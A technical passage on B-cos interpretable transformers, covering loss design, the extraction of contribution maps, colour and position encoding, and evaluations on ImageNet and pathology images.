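The first B-cos vision transformers used MaxOut instead of GELU. Each MaxOut neuron consists of two B-cos units and outputs the larger of their values, which is equivalent to multiplying one unit's output by 1 and the other's by 0. Böhle and colleagues found networks without normalisation much easier to train with MaxOut than with ReLU. They suspect that ReLU leaves some neurons stuck at zero, so they stop learning. MaxOut doubles the number of weights in the layers that use it. Since B-cos layers with B above 1 are already nonlinear, most of the later vision models have no activation functions.

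BERT's classification head also uses tanh, which maps its input to between −1 and 1 and has the gate tanh(x)/x. Wang and colleagues removed it, as they did sigmoid, because the gate became unstable near zero when they computed explanations. But the two functions behave differently there. The sigmoid gate, sigmoid(x)/x, grows without bound as x approaches zero, whereas tanh(x)/x approaches 1 and is undefined only at zero itself, where it becomes 0/0.

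Sigmoid's gate grows without limit near zero, however carefully it is implemented. Tanh is zero at zero, and for small x it is approximately x − x³/3, so its gate is approximately 1 − x²/3. This gate approaches 1 smoothly as x approaches zero and always stays between 0 and 1. At x = 0.01, for example, it is 0.99997.

Tanh causes difficulty only when a computer calculates the gate tanh(x)/x at or near x = 0. At exactly zero, it has to compute 0/0, which is undefined. In 16-bit arithmetic, this can also happen for nonzero inputs, because magnitudes below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero. Adding a small ε to the denominator makes the gate 0 instead of 1 at x = 0, and the division then fails at x = −ε. A program could instead return 1 for inputs very close to zero. Tanh is therefore compatible with an exact contribution map, and removing it is a practical choice. Wang and colleagues report that the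 nonlinearity from setting B above 1 can make up for the loss of tanh.

### The training loss and the output offset

Classifiers usually train with softmax cross-entropy. The softmax turns the output scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so with two classes, scores of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the other give the same loss as scores of 1 and −9. A network can therefore reach a low loss with little positive evidence for the correct class, as long as it has strong evidence against the others.

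B-cos classifiers use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If s(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) is the sigmoid of a score y, and t is the correct class, the loss is

−log s(yₜ) − Σₖ≠ₜ log(1 − s(yₖ)).

The first term depends only on the correct class's score. Its slope is −(1 − s(yₜ)), which is negative for every finite score, so a higher score always lowers the loss. When the correct class has a score of 1 and the other class has −9, this slope is −0.27. The corresponding slope of the softmax loss is only −0.00005, because the difference between the scores is already large.

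The earlier argument that training aligns the weights depends on this continuing reward for higher scores. Strictly, the argument holds only for networks without normalisation. In a network with normalisation layers, the learned factor γ has no upper limit, so training can also raise the score by increasing γ, which makes the inputs to later layers larger without improving alignment. Wang and colleagues use binary cross-entropy for text classifiers too, but not for language models, whose output layers remain ordinary linear layers.

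Binary cross-entropy also pushes down the scores of the wrong classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a score of zero for each of the 999 wrong ones would add 999 × 0.69, or about 692, to the loss. The network would have to find strong evidence against almost every class in every image. To avoid this, the vision models add a fixed offset b to each score before the sigmoid:

probability = s(y/T + b),

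where T is a fixed scaling factor. With C classes, Böhle and colleagues set b = log(1/(C − 1)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 1/C. For ImageNet, b is about −6.9, and 999 wrong classes with scores of zero now add only about 1 to the loss. The correct class, on the other hand, needs y/T = 6.9 just to reach a probability of 50%. The first vision transformers used log(0.01/0.99), about −4.6, which makes the default probability 1% for each class. These defaults add up to more than 100%, but binary cross-entropy does not require the probabilities to sum to 1.

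The constant offset b does not break completeness, because the contribution map explains the score y before the model adds b. The offset is not learned and is the same for every class, so it cannot favour one class over another.

Even without bias terms, a network can build its own constant from something that appears in every input. Böhle and colleagues found ImageNet models that did this with the image borders. In a ResNet-18, the borders contributed strongly to every class, and the object's features then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps were still complete, but they highlighted the borders instead of the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again.

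They fixed this by changing the target probability for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C. Because of the offset, a score of zero gives this probability, so making the scores of wrong classes negative no longer reduces the loss. After this change, the maps focused on the objects. A similar problem may occur in text, where BERT adds the same marker tokens to the start and end of every input. In the hate speech model with B = 2.5, Wang and colleagues found that these markers contributed more and that the model tended to predict the more common label.

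### Extracting the matrix

Once the constants are gone, computing a contribution map takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the input and record the cosine factors, attention weights, normalisation divisors and activation gates.
2. Treat all these recorded values as fixed numbers.
3. Run one backward pass from the chosen output score to the input embeddings or pixels. This gives the row of W(x) for that score.
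4. Multiply the row by the input, entry by entry, and add up the products for each token or pixel.

With the recorded values fixed, the rest of the network is a linear function of the input. The derivative of a linear function is its matrix, so a backward pass computes that matrix. The program must fix the divisor in LayerNorm but not the mean. If it also fixed the mean, −γμ/σ would become a constant, and the contributions would no longer add up to the score.

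The contributions should sum to the score up to rounding error, so comparing the two is a simple check for leftover constants or programming mistakes. Each class needs its own backward pass. To explain why one class scored higher than another, one can run the backward pass from the difference between their scores, and the contributions will add up to that difference.

The procedure is also fast and uses little memory. When Wang and colleagues tested it on film reviews, it took 0.08 seconds and 2.8 GB per example on an Nvidia H100 processor. The fastest post-hoc method they tested, DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers of a conventional model, took 0.76 seconds and 48 GB. Estimating Shapley values by sampling took 37 seconds.

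An ordinary gradient also takes one backward pass, but it includes the effect of the recorded values changing with the input. If a layer computes g(x)x, where x is a single number, its derivative is g(x) + g′(x)x. The extraction procedure keeps only g(x).

| Component | What extraction holds fixed | What the ordinary gradient also includes |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos unit | Cosine factor | Changes in the angle between input and weights |
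| Attention | Attention weights | Changes in where each token attends |
| LayerNorm | Divisor σ(x) | Changes in the spread of the coordinates |
| GELU | Gate | Changes in the gate |
| ReLU or MaxOut | Which unit passes its signal on | Nothing, except at the switching point |

Treating the gates as constants gives the same contributions as gradient times input in a bias-free network that contains only linear layers and ReLU or MaxOut. With GELU, the two methods can give contributions of opposite sign. At x = −1, the gate is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08. Multiplying the input by the gate gives −0.16, which is GELU's output, while gradient times input gives +0.08.

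The difference is greatest for LayerNorm. Ignoring the small constant added to the variance, scaling the input up or down does not change the output, so gradient times input sums to zero for each output coordinate. In the example with x = (3, 1, 2), the three values for the first output coordinate are 0.61, 0.20 and −0.82, which sum to zero apart from rounding. The extracted contributions are 2.45, −0.41 and −0.82, which sum to the actual output, 1.22.

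## How tokens and positions enter the model

The backward pass that produces a contribution map ends at the model's input, which is a grid of pixels for an image and a list of embeddings for a text. In both cases the model also needs the position of each part. How the model encodes colours, words and positions therefore determines which of them can receive a score.

### Six colour channels

An image file normally stores each pixel as three numbers, r, g and b, for the amounts of red, green and blue, scaled here to between 0 and 1. A pixel's contribution is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its weight, so a black pixel, (0, 0, 0), contributes zero whatever the weights are. The darkest feathers in a photograph of a black swan could therefore never count as evidence for "black swan". Training would make this worse, because larger outputs reduce the loss and bright pixels produce them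 more easily.

The B-cos vision models therefore store six numbers per pixel, one for each colour and one for its complement:

(r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b).

Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six values add up to 3 for every colour, so dark and bright pixels have the same amount of signal for the network to weight, as Böhle and colleagues write in *B-cos Alignment*. But the vectors differ in length. Black, white and pure red have length 1.73, while a medium grey, with all six values at 0.5, has length 1.22. The length of the input limits a B-cos unit's output, so grey areas remain at a slight disadvantage.

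The complements also bring in a constant, although the map accounts for it. If the weights for r and 1−r are u and v, the two channels together contribute

ur + v(1−r) = (u − v)r + v.

The last term does not depend on the colour, but it belongs to a particular pixel, so the map assigns it to that pixel and the contributions still add up to the score. When the weights u and v are equal, the result is the same for any shade of red. A network without biases can therefore get a constant from any pixel, which may make it easier to learn behaviours like the use of image borders described earlier.

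The encoding also makes it possible to draw the weights in colour. Training turns the weights towards the direction of the input but does not fix their length, so the colour has to be recoverable from direction alone. With three channels, the nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) and the bright red pixel (1, 0, 0) point in the same direction. With six channels, the cosine between them is 0.67. Each pair of complements adds up to 1, so dividing each pair by its sum recovers the colour even if the pixel's whole vector has been multiplied by an unknown number.

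Böhle and colleagues draw the explanation for a class from that class's row of W(x), which has six weights per pixel. They keep only the pixels with a positive contribution, and make pixels with longer weight vectors more opaque. To get a pixel's colour, they pair the first weight with the fourth, the second with the fifth and the third with the sixth, then divide the first weight in each pair by the pair's sum. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) give the colour (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), a muted red. If the two weights in a pair have opposite signs, the result isn't a valid colour value, so a program has to clip it.

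The resulting picture often looks like the object cut out of the photograph, but its colours come from the weights, not from the pixels. It also leaves out all negative evidence. The contribution map shows both positive contributions, usually in red, and negative ones, usually in blue.

In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle and colleagues scale the colours of each contribution map to that map's own largest values, so a weak explanation can look as vivid as a strong one. In their grid of four images, the positive contributions added up to 13.6 for the black swan, 7.0 for a digital clock, 5.2 for a lion and 3.3 for a forklift. The forklift map looks much fainter when all four maps share a scale.

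### From pixels to image tokens

A vision transformer usually turns image patches into tokens by multiplying each patch by the same matrix. This is a convolution whose step equals its filter width, so the patches do not overlap. With the common patch size of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. In a B-cos model, each token is the output of B-cos transforms, and the two 2023 papers report experiments with three ways of producing it.

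| Model | What turns pixels into tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer, *B-cos Alignment* | One B-cos convolution over separate patches |
| Vision transformer with a convolutional stem, *B-cos Alignment* | Four B-cos convolutional layers |
| *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* | The first 13, 38 or 87 layers of a trained B-cos DenseNet-121, then one B-cos convolution |

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional image classifier. Its feature maps shrink with depth, so to produce the same number of tokens after 13, 38 or 87 layers, the final convolution used filters 4, 2 or 1 positions wide, respectively. To save computation, Böhle and colleagues froze the DenseNet's weights and trained only the parts after it. For some of the architectures, they also trained the full model and got comparable results. They multiplied the DenseNet features by 1,000 to keep the signal from fading.

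All three designs compute a token pᵢ as a matrix times the image, pᵢ = Wᵢ(x)x. If gᵢ is the part of the class's row that multiplies token i, the score is

Σᵢ gᵢpᵢ = (Σᵢ gᵢWᵢ(x)) x.

The expression in brackets is the row for the pixels. Suppose three single-channel pixels have the values 1, 2 and 1. Token 1 is half the first pixel plus half the second, which gives 1.5, and token 2 is half the second pixel plus the third, which gives 2. If the class weights are 2 for token 1 and −1 for token 2, the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The second pixel contributes 2 through token 1 and −1 through token 2, for a total of 1. The first pixel contributes 1 and the third −1, so the three contributions add up to the score of 1.

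If the model splits the image into separate patches, each pixel belongs to one token, and the contributions of the pixels in a patch add up exactly to that token's contribution. If a convolutional network comes first, a pixel can affect many tokens, and the calculation sums its contributions through all of them. Either way, the resulting map has one value per pixel, while an attention map has only one per token. After 87 convolutional layers, a token also contains information from well outside its own square, so an attention map laid over the image would be misleading as well as coarse.

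The calculation requires the convolutional network to be dynamic linear too. If a conventional DenseNet preceded the transformer, the map would be complete for the tokens but not for the pixels.

The choice of tokens has a large effect on the maps. In *B-cos Alignment*, plain B-cos vision transformers scored 69.8% to 74.6% on the grid pointing game, depending on size, while those with a convolutional stem scored 86.5% to 87.4%. A uniform map would score 25%. The models with the stem also produced maps that were less sparse and changed less when the researchers shifted the image slightly along its diagonal. The researchers suggest that early attention layers in the plain models mix unrelated patches that look alike, and that tokens with more meaningful content avoid this. The stem also makes the models more accurate, so some of the gain could come from better recognition.

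### Position vectors act as constants

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, except through whatever information about position the designers supply. If a model averages its tokens before it classifies the image, as the first B-cos vision transformers do, then shuffling the tokens would not change any class score. The usual remedy is to learn a vector eᵢ for each position and add it to the token there, so that the transformer receives pᵢ + eᵢ. For the whole image, with W(x) now standing for the transformer's matrix, this gives

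W(x)(p + e) = W(x)p + W(x)e.

The first term can be traced back to the pixels as before. In the second term, e is the same for every image and multiplies no pixel. The term still varies between images because W(x) does, so it is another case of the input-dependent constant b(x). In the three-pixel example, adding position values of 0.5 to token 1 and 0.2 to token 2 raises the score from 1 to 1.8 if the weights stay the same. The pixels still account for 1, and the positions account for the other 0.8.

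Böhle and colleagues also avoided added positions because they force the weights of a B-cos unit to align with a mixture of content and position. Suppose the content is (1, 0), and the position vectors for two places are (0, 1) and (0, −1). At B = 2, a unit with the weight (1, 0), which responds only to the content, outputs 0.71 in both places, compared with 1 if the model added no position. A unit with the weight (0.71, 0.71) outputs 1.41 in the first place and 0 in the second. Alignment pressure therefore favours units that respond to a certain content in a certain place, which could make the model generalise less well.

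### Position terms in the attention weights

To keep content and position apart, the same researchers moved the position information into the attention weights. Each head in each layer learns a matrix M, whose entry mᵢⱼ expresses how much position i should attend to position j, regardless of what is there. (The paper calls this matrix B, but it has nothing to do with the exponent.) If S is the matrix of ordinary attention scores sᵢⱼ, the additive and multiplicative versions are

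A_add = softmax(S + M),

A_mul = softmax(S) × softmax(M),

where × multiplies matching entries. Both matrices take the place of A(X) in A(X)VX, so the layer has no new constant. M changes how much each token contributes but receives no contribution itself.

A term added inside the softmax multiplies the attention weight, because exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) = exp(sᵢⱼ) exp(mᵢⱼ). Let aᵢⱼ be the weights from the content alone, softmax(S), and bᵢⱼ the weights from position alone, softmax(M). The additive version then equals

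aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖbᵢₖ.

The numerator is the multiplicative version, so the only difference is that the additive formula rescales the products to add up to 1.

In the earlier attention example, token 2 gave weights of 0.27 to token 1 and 0.73 to itself. If the position weights are 0.67 for token 1 and 0.33 for token 2, the multiplicative weights are the products, 0.18 and 0.24, which add up to only 0.42. Dividing both by their sum gives the additive weights, 0.42 and 0.58.

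The multiplicative weights can become very small. If 196 tokens all have equal content and position weights, the products for one token add up to 1/196. To compensate, Böhle and colleagues multiplied the layers' outputs by an extra factor of 10 in these models.

The three ways of supplying positions were compared on ImageNet, using tokens from 87 DenseNet layers. The models came in three standard sizes, with 192, 384 and 768 numbers per token.

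| Model size | Vector added to tokens | Additive term in attention | Multiplicative term in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 71.0% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Small | 74.3% | 74.3% | 76.6% |
| Base | 73.1% | 73.9% | 76.7% |

Another comparison in the same paper gives 74.9% instead of 75.6% for the Tiny model with the multiplicative term. Even with the lower figure, the multiplicative version scores more than 2 points higher than the others at every size.

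The researchers think the gain could come from separating content from position. The additive term also separates them, with the same number of learned values, but it gained at most 0.8 points over added vectors. Since the two formulas differ only in the rescaling, the rest of the gain must come from the rescaling or its effects on training. Rescaling may help by letting a head's total attention drop close to zero when no token suits both its content and its position weights, whereas ordinary softmax weights always sum to 1. The extra factor of 10 may also have helped. In preliminary experiments, conventional vision transformers did not benefit significantly from the multiplicative term.

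In *B-cos Alignment*, published later the same year, Böhle and colleagues returned to adding a position vector to each token. They acknowledge that this makes the pixel contributions incomplete, but report that it did not make the models less interpretable in their experiments. They leave a design without such constants to future work, although the attention terms in their earlier paper are already one such design.

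The pointing game can't measure how much the positions matter here, because it compares only contributions that are in the pixel map. Measuring this directly would be simple, since the backward pass that gives the pixel map also gives the row for the tokens. Multiplying this row by the position vectors gives the missing contribution at each position. Showing these contributions beside the pixel map would make the explanation complete again.

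### Text embeddings

For text, the calculation stops at the embeddings. A tokenizer turns each word or word fragment into a number, its place in a list of tokens, and the model uses that number to look up a vector. Multiplying the number itself by a weight would be meaningless, because token 2,000 is not twice token 1,000.

Tracing contributions back only as far as a token's embedding gives the same score as tracing them one step further. We could write the embedding lookup as a matrix multiplied by a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The extra step would then assign the embedding's entire contribution to that 1.

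BERT adds three vectors for each token: a word embedding tᵢ, a position embedding eᵢ, and a token-type embedding zᵢ, which distinguishes the first of two joined texts from the second. Wang and colleagues assign the score to the sum of all three. If wᵢ is the matching part of the class's row, the token's score is

wᵢᵀ(tᵢ + eᵢ + zᵢ) = wᵢᵀtᵢ + wᵢᵀeᵢ + wᵢᵀzᵢ.

For instance, let wᵢ be (1, 2), the word embedding (0.5, 0.2), the position embedding (0.1, 0.3) and the type embedding (0, 0.1). Their dot products with wᵢ are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, so the map shows 1.8 for this word, but only half of that comes from the word embedding. An added vector of the same kind as the position embedding makes the pixel maps in *B-cos Alignment* incomplete. The text maps are complete because Wang and colleagues count the position embedding as part of the input, but this mixes a word's meaning with its position.

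This also complicates the masking tests. Replacing a word with BERT's mask token changes the word embedding but not the position and type embeddings, so the test removes only part of what the score covers. Because the three parts add, a program could report them separately with little extra computation.

Each embedding in the base version of BERT has 768 numbers, and the token's score is the sum of 768 products. An alternative is the L2 norm of the products, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two products are 3 and −3, they cancel in the model's output and their sum is 0, but their L2 norm is about 4.2. The norm is also never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and the norms of all tokens don't add up to the output score. Wang and colleagues found that the sum gave more faithful results. The sum is also practical because adding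 the scores of a word's fragments gives the score of the whole word.

BERT's marker tokens, [CLS] at the start of each text and [SEP] at the end, mean nothing to a reader, but they have embeddings like any other token, so their dot products with the row are usually not zero. [CLS] has an especially direct route to the output because the classifier uses the final vector at its position, and the residual connections carry its original embedding there. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues never mask [CLS] in their tests.

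The input vector of [CLS] is identical in every text because the token, its position and its type never change. It can therefore act as a bias, which the map will show as the token's contribution. The vector for [SEP] varies only with its position, which in a single text depends on the text's length. A high score for either token may mean that the model relies on something other than the words, as the hate speech model with B = 2.5 seemed to do. Hiding the two tokens would make the map cleaner, but the remaining scores would no longer add up to the output.

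### Rotary positions

Llama models add no position vector to the embeddings. They use rotary positions, which turn each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's place in the text. The method treats a query as a series of coordinate pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate. Let Rᵢ be the matrix that performs all these rotations for position i. The score of token j for token i, leaving out the usual fixed divisor, becomes

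sᵢⱼ = (RᵢQxᵢ)ᵀ(RⱼKxⱼ) = (Qxᵢ)ᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ (Kxⱼ).

The second step works because undoing the rotation for position i and then applying the rotation for position j leaves a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The score therefore depends on the contents of the two tokens and how far apart they are.

Rotary positions leave the values unrotated, so the output is still Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ, and the block of W(X) from token j to token i is still aᵢⱼV. Positions affect only the number aᵢⱼ in this block. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' B-cos version of Llama, which also has B-cos transforms for queries, keys and values. The cosine factors change the queries and keys before the rotation, and the attention weights still multiply unrotated values. Rotary positions therefore add no constant, and the scores of the word embeddings can add up to the full output without any share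 for position.

Position can still change the output a great deal. Suppose a head attends to two earlier words with identical keys, one with the value 4 and the other with the value 0. If the rotation gives a score of 0.5 to a word one place back and −0.5 to a word two places back, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The head then outputs 2.92 when the word with the value 4 is nearer, and 1.08 when the two words swap places. In both cases the map assigns the whole output to the word with the value 4, and no entry shows that word order caused the difference. The map also fails to show the effect of a word that only redirects attention.

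BERT and GPT-2 add position embeddings to their word embeddings, so a token's position contributes directly through the values and also changes the queries and keys. A token's score includes only the direct contribution. The score therefore covers both the word and its position in B-cos GPT-2, but only the word in B-cos Llama, so the same score for the same word does not mean quite the same thing in the two models.

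## B-cos vision transformers trained from scratch

The first B-cos vision transformers date from January 2023, when Böhle and colleagues compared nine of them with conventional models on ImageNet. They trained eight more for *B-cos Alignment*, which followed in June. Both studies report top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class gets the highest score) and test the contribution maps. Another group trained B-cos transformers on microscope images and asked medical experts to judge the image regions the models relied on.

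### Accuracy on ImageNet

In the January study, only the transformer layers started from random weights. They received features from a frozen DenseNet-121, cut off after 13, 38 or 87 layers. Each B-cos model had a counterpart of the same size that used a conventional transformer and DenseNet. All the transformers trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with the same data augmentation. The B-cos models used B = 2 and the multiplicative position term in attention.

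| Transformer size | DenseNet layers | Conventional | B-cos | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 13 | 71.4% | 71.1% | −0.3 |
| Tiny | 38 | 72.1% | 74.3% | +2.2 |
| Tiny | 87 | 74.6% | 75.6% | +1.0 |
| Small | 13 | 73.0% | 74.2% | +1.2 |
| Small | 38 | 74.5% | 75.7% | +1.2 |
| Small | 87 | 74.9% | 76.6% | +1.7 |
| Base | 13 | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.8 |
| Base | 38 | 74.3% | 76.6% | +2.3 |
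| Base | 87 | 74.5% | 76.7% | +2.2 |

The B-cos models won eight of the nine comparisons. Their average lead grew with size, from 1.0 point for Tiny to 1.4 for Small and 2.1 for Base. The one loss came from the smallest transformer on the fewest convolutional layers. (The figure of 74.9% belongs to the Base model on 13 layers. The Tiny model on 87 layers reached 75.6% here, the same as in the test of position terms.)

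Much of this lead depends on how the models encode positions. With ordinary position vectors, the Tiny, Small and Base B-cos models on 87 DenseNet layers were 3.6, 0.6 and 1.4 points less accurate than the conventional models in the table. With the multiplicative term, all three were more accurate than the conventional models. The term did not significantly help conventional transformers, so it seems to correct a weakness of B-cos models rather than improve transformers in general.

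The B-cos models also had more weights than the conventional ones because they used MaxOut. When Böhle and colleagues removed MaxOut from the transformer layers, the Tiny models became significantly less accurate, but the Small and Base models did about as well as before and still matched the conventional ones, so the extra weights don't explain the results for the larger sizes. The B-cos models were trained with binary cross-entropy and batches of 256 images, while the conventional models used softmax cross-entropy and batches of 1,024 because those settings suited them better. For the frozen part, the researchers chose a B-cos DenseNet trained on an improved schedule because it was as accurate as the standard conventional DenseNet.

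Böhle and colleagues also caution that more tuning of the conventional models could erase a lead of one or two points, because the accuracy of vision transformers depends heavily on data augmentation, regularisation and the length of training. All the models in the comparison used the same 100-epoch schedule, so the results can't show how the gap would change with longer training.

For *B-cos Alignment*, Böhle and colleagues trained the eight models from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs, without the frozen network. Half were plain vision transformers, and half had a stem of four convolutional layers. This is a harder test of the design because the transformer has to learn its own low-level features. The smallest plain models fell furthest behind their conventional counterparts, and the gap was smaller for larger models and for those with the stem. The January results hint at the same pattern,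 since the only B-cos model to do worse than its conventional counterpart there was the smallest, on the shallowest stack of convolutions.

### The grid pointing game

A contribution map for "lion" should highlight the lion, but on an ordinary photograph it is hard to say which pixels a classifier should use. The grid pointing game avoids this problem by combining four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. Evidence for "lion" should then come from the quarter containing the lion.

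Böhle and colleagues made 250 such grids. For each grid, they drew classes at random and picked the image from each class that the model classified most confidently, excluding images used in earlier grids. The grids measured 448 by 448 pixels, but a vision transformer with learned positions accepts only one image size, so the researchers shrank them to 224 by 224. Each photograph then covered 112 by 112 pixels, or 49 of the 196 tokens.

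If cₚ is the contribution of pixel p to the score of a class, and G is the quarter that shows this class, the result is

Σₚ∈G max(cₚ, 0) / Σₚ max(cₚ, 0).

A map with positive contributions totaling 6 in the correct quarter and 4 in the rest of the grid scores 60%. Negative contributions don't count. A uniform map scores 25%. Any map that is the same for all four classes also averages 25%, because its shares in the four quarters add up to 100%.

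The researchers computed the B-cos maps and six post-hoc explanations on the same nine B-cos models. Three of the post-hoc methods use attention: the attention weights of the last layer, rollout, and GradSAM, which combines attention with gradients. The other three are gradient times input; Grad-CAM, which weights internal features by their gradients; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The researchers also ran all six methods on the conventional models, together with two forms of relevance propagation. No propagation rules existed for B-cos transformers, so relevance propagation could not be compared with the B-cos maps on the same network.

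| Comparison | Best rival in the pointing game | B-cos score relative to it | Best rival in pixel removal | B-cos score relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals on the same B-cos models | Rollout | 2.47 times | Rollout | 1.99 times |
| Rivals on conventional models | Integrated gradients | 2.32 times | Last-layer attention | Much higher on average |

The ratio of 2.47 is less impressive than it looks because the best rival, rollout, scored at chance. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so its average is 25% by construction. The gradient-based methods therefore did no better than chance on these models. The ratio implies that the B-cos maps put about 62% of their positive contribution in the correct quarter. By the same calculation, integrated gradients scored about 27% on the conventional models. The B-cos maps clearly find the right photograph more often than chance, while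 their rivals barely do, but the test is of little use for ranking the rivals.

The models in *B-cos Alignment* did better still. The plain transformers scored about 70% to 75%, and those with a stem scored about 87%. These figures depend on the details of the test. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces a post-hoc method for vision transformers based on decomposing gradients, tests B-cos maps in two localisation settings. The plain B-cos transformer scores 79.7 in one and 69.4 in the other, and the version with a stem scores 87.7 and 75.6.

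*DAVE* also reports that its own maps improve on the inherent B-cos maps of these models. The B-cos map splits the score exactly under the model's own matrix. If another method's map can localise better on the same network, then results in the pointing game must depend on something besides agreement with that matrix, which complicates its use as a measure of faithfulness.

A map that shades the whole correct quarter evenly scores 100%, even if the model used only the lion's mane. A map with a single positive pixel in that quarter also scores 100%, however large the negative contributions around it. But if the model takes the water in a neighbouring photograph as evidence for "black swan", a faithful map would show this and lose points for it.

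The grids are also unlike a classifier's normal inputs. They contain sharp seams and four shrunken objects, each from a photograph that the model classifies with great confidence. A high score shows that the map can separate the evidence for different classes when that evidence is far apart and the model is confident. People most need an explanation when the object overlaps a misleading background or the model gets the photograph wrong, and the game doesn't include these cases.

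### Removing pixels

The other test in the January study removes pixels according to an explanation map's ranking and measures the model's confidence in the correct class. If the map ranks pixels well, removing the top-ranked ones should lower confidence quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should hardly change it.

Böhle and colleagues took the 250 images that each model classified correctly with the highest confidence. They removed up to 25% of the pixels (about 12,500 in a 224 by 224 image), starting with the most important in one run and the least important in another. They recorded the confidence at nine equally spaced points, divided it by its starting value and measured the area between the two curves. The area is large when confidence drops sharply as the most important pixels are removed but holds steady as the least important are removed.

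On the same B-cos models, the area for the contribution maps was on average 1.99 times that for rollout, the next best method. This is stronger evidence than the pointing game result because rollout can do well on this test. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that does not depend on the class may still rank the pixels sensibly.

The comparison with conventional models is weaker. The B-cos maps had a much larger area than the conventional models' best explanation, but the researchers note that this could reflect a difference in the models' stability. A network whose confidence drops after any small damage gives different curves from a robust one, whatever the quality of its explanations.

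Removing a pixel also means something different in the two kinds of model. The researchers set the pixel's channels to zero, which represents no colour in the six-channel encoding of a B-cos model. In a conventional model with three channels, zeros represent a colour that depends on how the program scales the image.

The choice of filling matters even within one model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tests nine ways to fill in removed pixels, using 6,000 explanations of a pretrained vision transformer. Under deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, the ranking of explanation methods depended so much on the filling that the paper calls the measure unreliable. Insertion, which starts from a blank image and restores the important pixels, was somewhat more stable. Böhle and colleagues used only zeros, so rollout or another competing method might score closer to the B-cos maps with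 a blurred or average-coloured filling.

One problem with deletion tests is that an image full of holes lies outside the training data, so the model may react to the holes themselves. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a test that deletes one part of an image at a time and keeps the altered images within the model's domain. Its scores can also be compared between models, unlike those of older deletion tests. Among 23 explanation methods, models with built-in explanations beat standard models by a large margin. This fairer test supports the general approach behind B-cos networks, but the result is for such models as a group and doesn't show how B-cos transformers compare with the rest. The paper also found a trade-off between a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, which the January study did not find on ImageNet.

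Removing pixels also changes the cosine factors and attention weights that the contribution map holds fixed. The January result is therefore evidence that the map still ranks pixels usefully when both change, at least on images that are easy for the model.

### What the maps look like

Böhle and colleagues show maps for a few dozen photographs and grids. The B-cos maps follow the outlines of objects closely. Gradient-based maps of the same models look more like scattered noise, and attention maps show coarse blocks. The researchers also ran post-hoc methods on a conventional transformer with the same photographs and found none as detailed.

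How these pictures look depends partly on the colour scale. Each map's scale ends at the 99.9th percentile of its absolute values, so a few extreme pixels can't make the rest look pale. When the researchers put the maps for several classes on a common scale, the maps from integrated gradients changed most, along with the faint B-cos map for the forklift.

The visible weaknesses are mostly in the plain transformers' maps, which are sparser. A few bright specks on an object are harder to read than a clear outline, although a sparse map may be just as exact.

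Each map also explains only one image. Böhle and colleagues point out that such maps do not directly show which features a model relies on across a dataset, and that convincing maps could give users a false sense of security about how the model will behave on new data. For example, a user could look through hundreds of good maps without seeing the one kind of photograph where the model relies on a watermark.

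### A pathology model and its expert study

Pathologists diagnose cancer from the shapes of cells and tissue, so they can judge whether a model relies on sensible features. Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024) built a B-cos vision transformer for tissue images in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*. They replaced all linear transformations, including those for queries, keys and values, with B-cos transforms at B = 2. They also removed the ReLU activations, used MaxOut and encoded each pixel in six channels. The models came in two sizes, Tiny and Small, whose conventional versions have 5 million and 22 million weights. Both used patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

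The researchers used three public datasets. NCT-CRC-HE-100K contains 100,000 training and validation images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 7,180 more for testing. Munich-AML-Morphology has about 18,000 images of single white blood cells, and some cell types are hundreds of times rarer than others. TCGA-COAD-20X comes from 38 annotated slides of colon cancer and is similarly unbalanced. The researchers trained models from scratch on the first two datasets and fine-tuned the NCT models on the third for two epochs.

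The table gives the results with the ordinary softmax loss. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The F1 values for the blood cells are far below the accuracies, which suggests that F1 was averaged over classes, with rare cell types counting as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Size | F1, conventional | F1, B-cos | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, B-cos |
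|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCT (tissue) | Tiny | 90.9 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| NCT (tissue) | Small | 89.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Munich (blood cells) | Tiny | 57.3 | 54.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Munich (blood cells) | Small | 56.3 | 52.9 | 93.1 | 89.8 |
| TCGA (tissue, fine-tuned) | Tiny | 57.1 | 61.0 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| TCGA (tissue, fine-tuned) | Small | 56.3 | 60.2 | 78.6 | 76.3 |

Trained from scratch, the B-cos models were 1.0 to 1.6 points less accurate than their conventional counterparts on the tissue images and 3.0 to 3.3 points less accurate on the blood cells. The Small B-cos model was less accurate on the blood cells even though it trained for 45 epochs and its counterpart for 30.

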